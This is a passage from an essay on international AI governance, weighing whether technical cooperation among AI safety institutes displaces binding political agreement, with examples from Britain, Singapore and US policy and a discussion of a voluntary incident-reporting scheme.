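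The opposing worry is that technical work lets governments appear to act while they avoid commitments. A minister who wants to put off regulation can point to a conference, a fund and a network of experts, all of which are much easier to support than a ban on releasing a company's model. Nobody prominent seems to have made this accusation against the Singapore Consensus in particular. The closest thing to it is the paper's own warning about "safetywashing", meaning the use of safety to justify research that does not make anyone safer on balance. The warning is aimed at developers, but a government could do something similar with a research programme.

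American policy fits this worry too. The American institute works on voluntary standards, and an administration that opposes binding standards can present the voluntary ones as sufficient. But President Trump would almost certainly have opposed global rules even if the Network had never existed. Technical cooperation is a harmful substitute only if it displaces an agreement that governments would otherwise have made, and there is no good evidence that it has.

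Britain and Singapore are evidence against the view that technical cooperation displaces political agreement. Britain refused to sign the summit statement in Paris in 2025, spent the next year and a half on testing and research, and then signed the Paris Call in November 2026. Singapore, which did the most of any government to promote a technical consensus, evidently did not think it was enough, because it went from hosting researchers to proposing a UN framework convention.

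Technical and political work also overlap. NIST expected the Network's discussions to continue at the New Delhi summit, and the Alignment Project announced new funding there. Leaders at a summit can set a deadline or a budget for technical bodies, which can in turn give the leaders something specific to agree on.

Under Wong's proposed incident-reporting scheme, engineers and officials from willing countries could define an incident, design a form and decide who may read the reports without a treaty. They would learn which questions companies can answer and which details are too dangerous to circulate, and a later law could build on that. But a voluntary scheme would mostly receive reports from companies that are already careful. The company with the most to hide would stay away, and the number of reports might make governments think they knew more than they did. To avoid this, participating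 countries could set a deadline at the start for deciding whether to make reporting compulsory.
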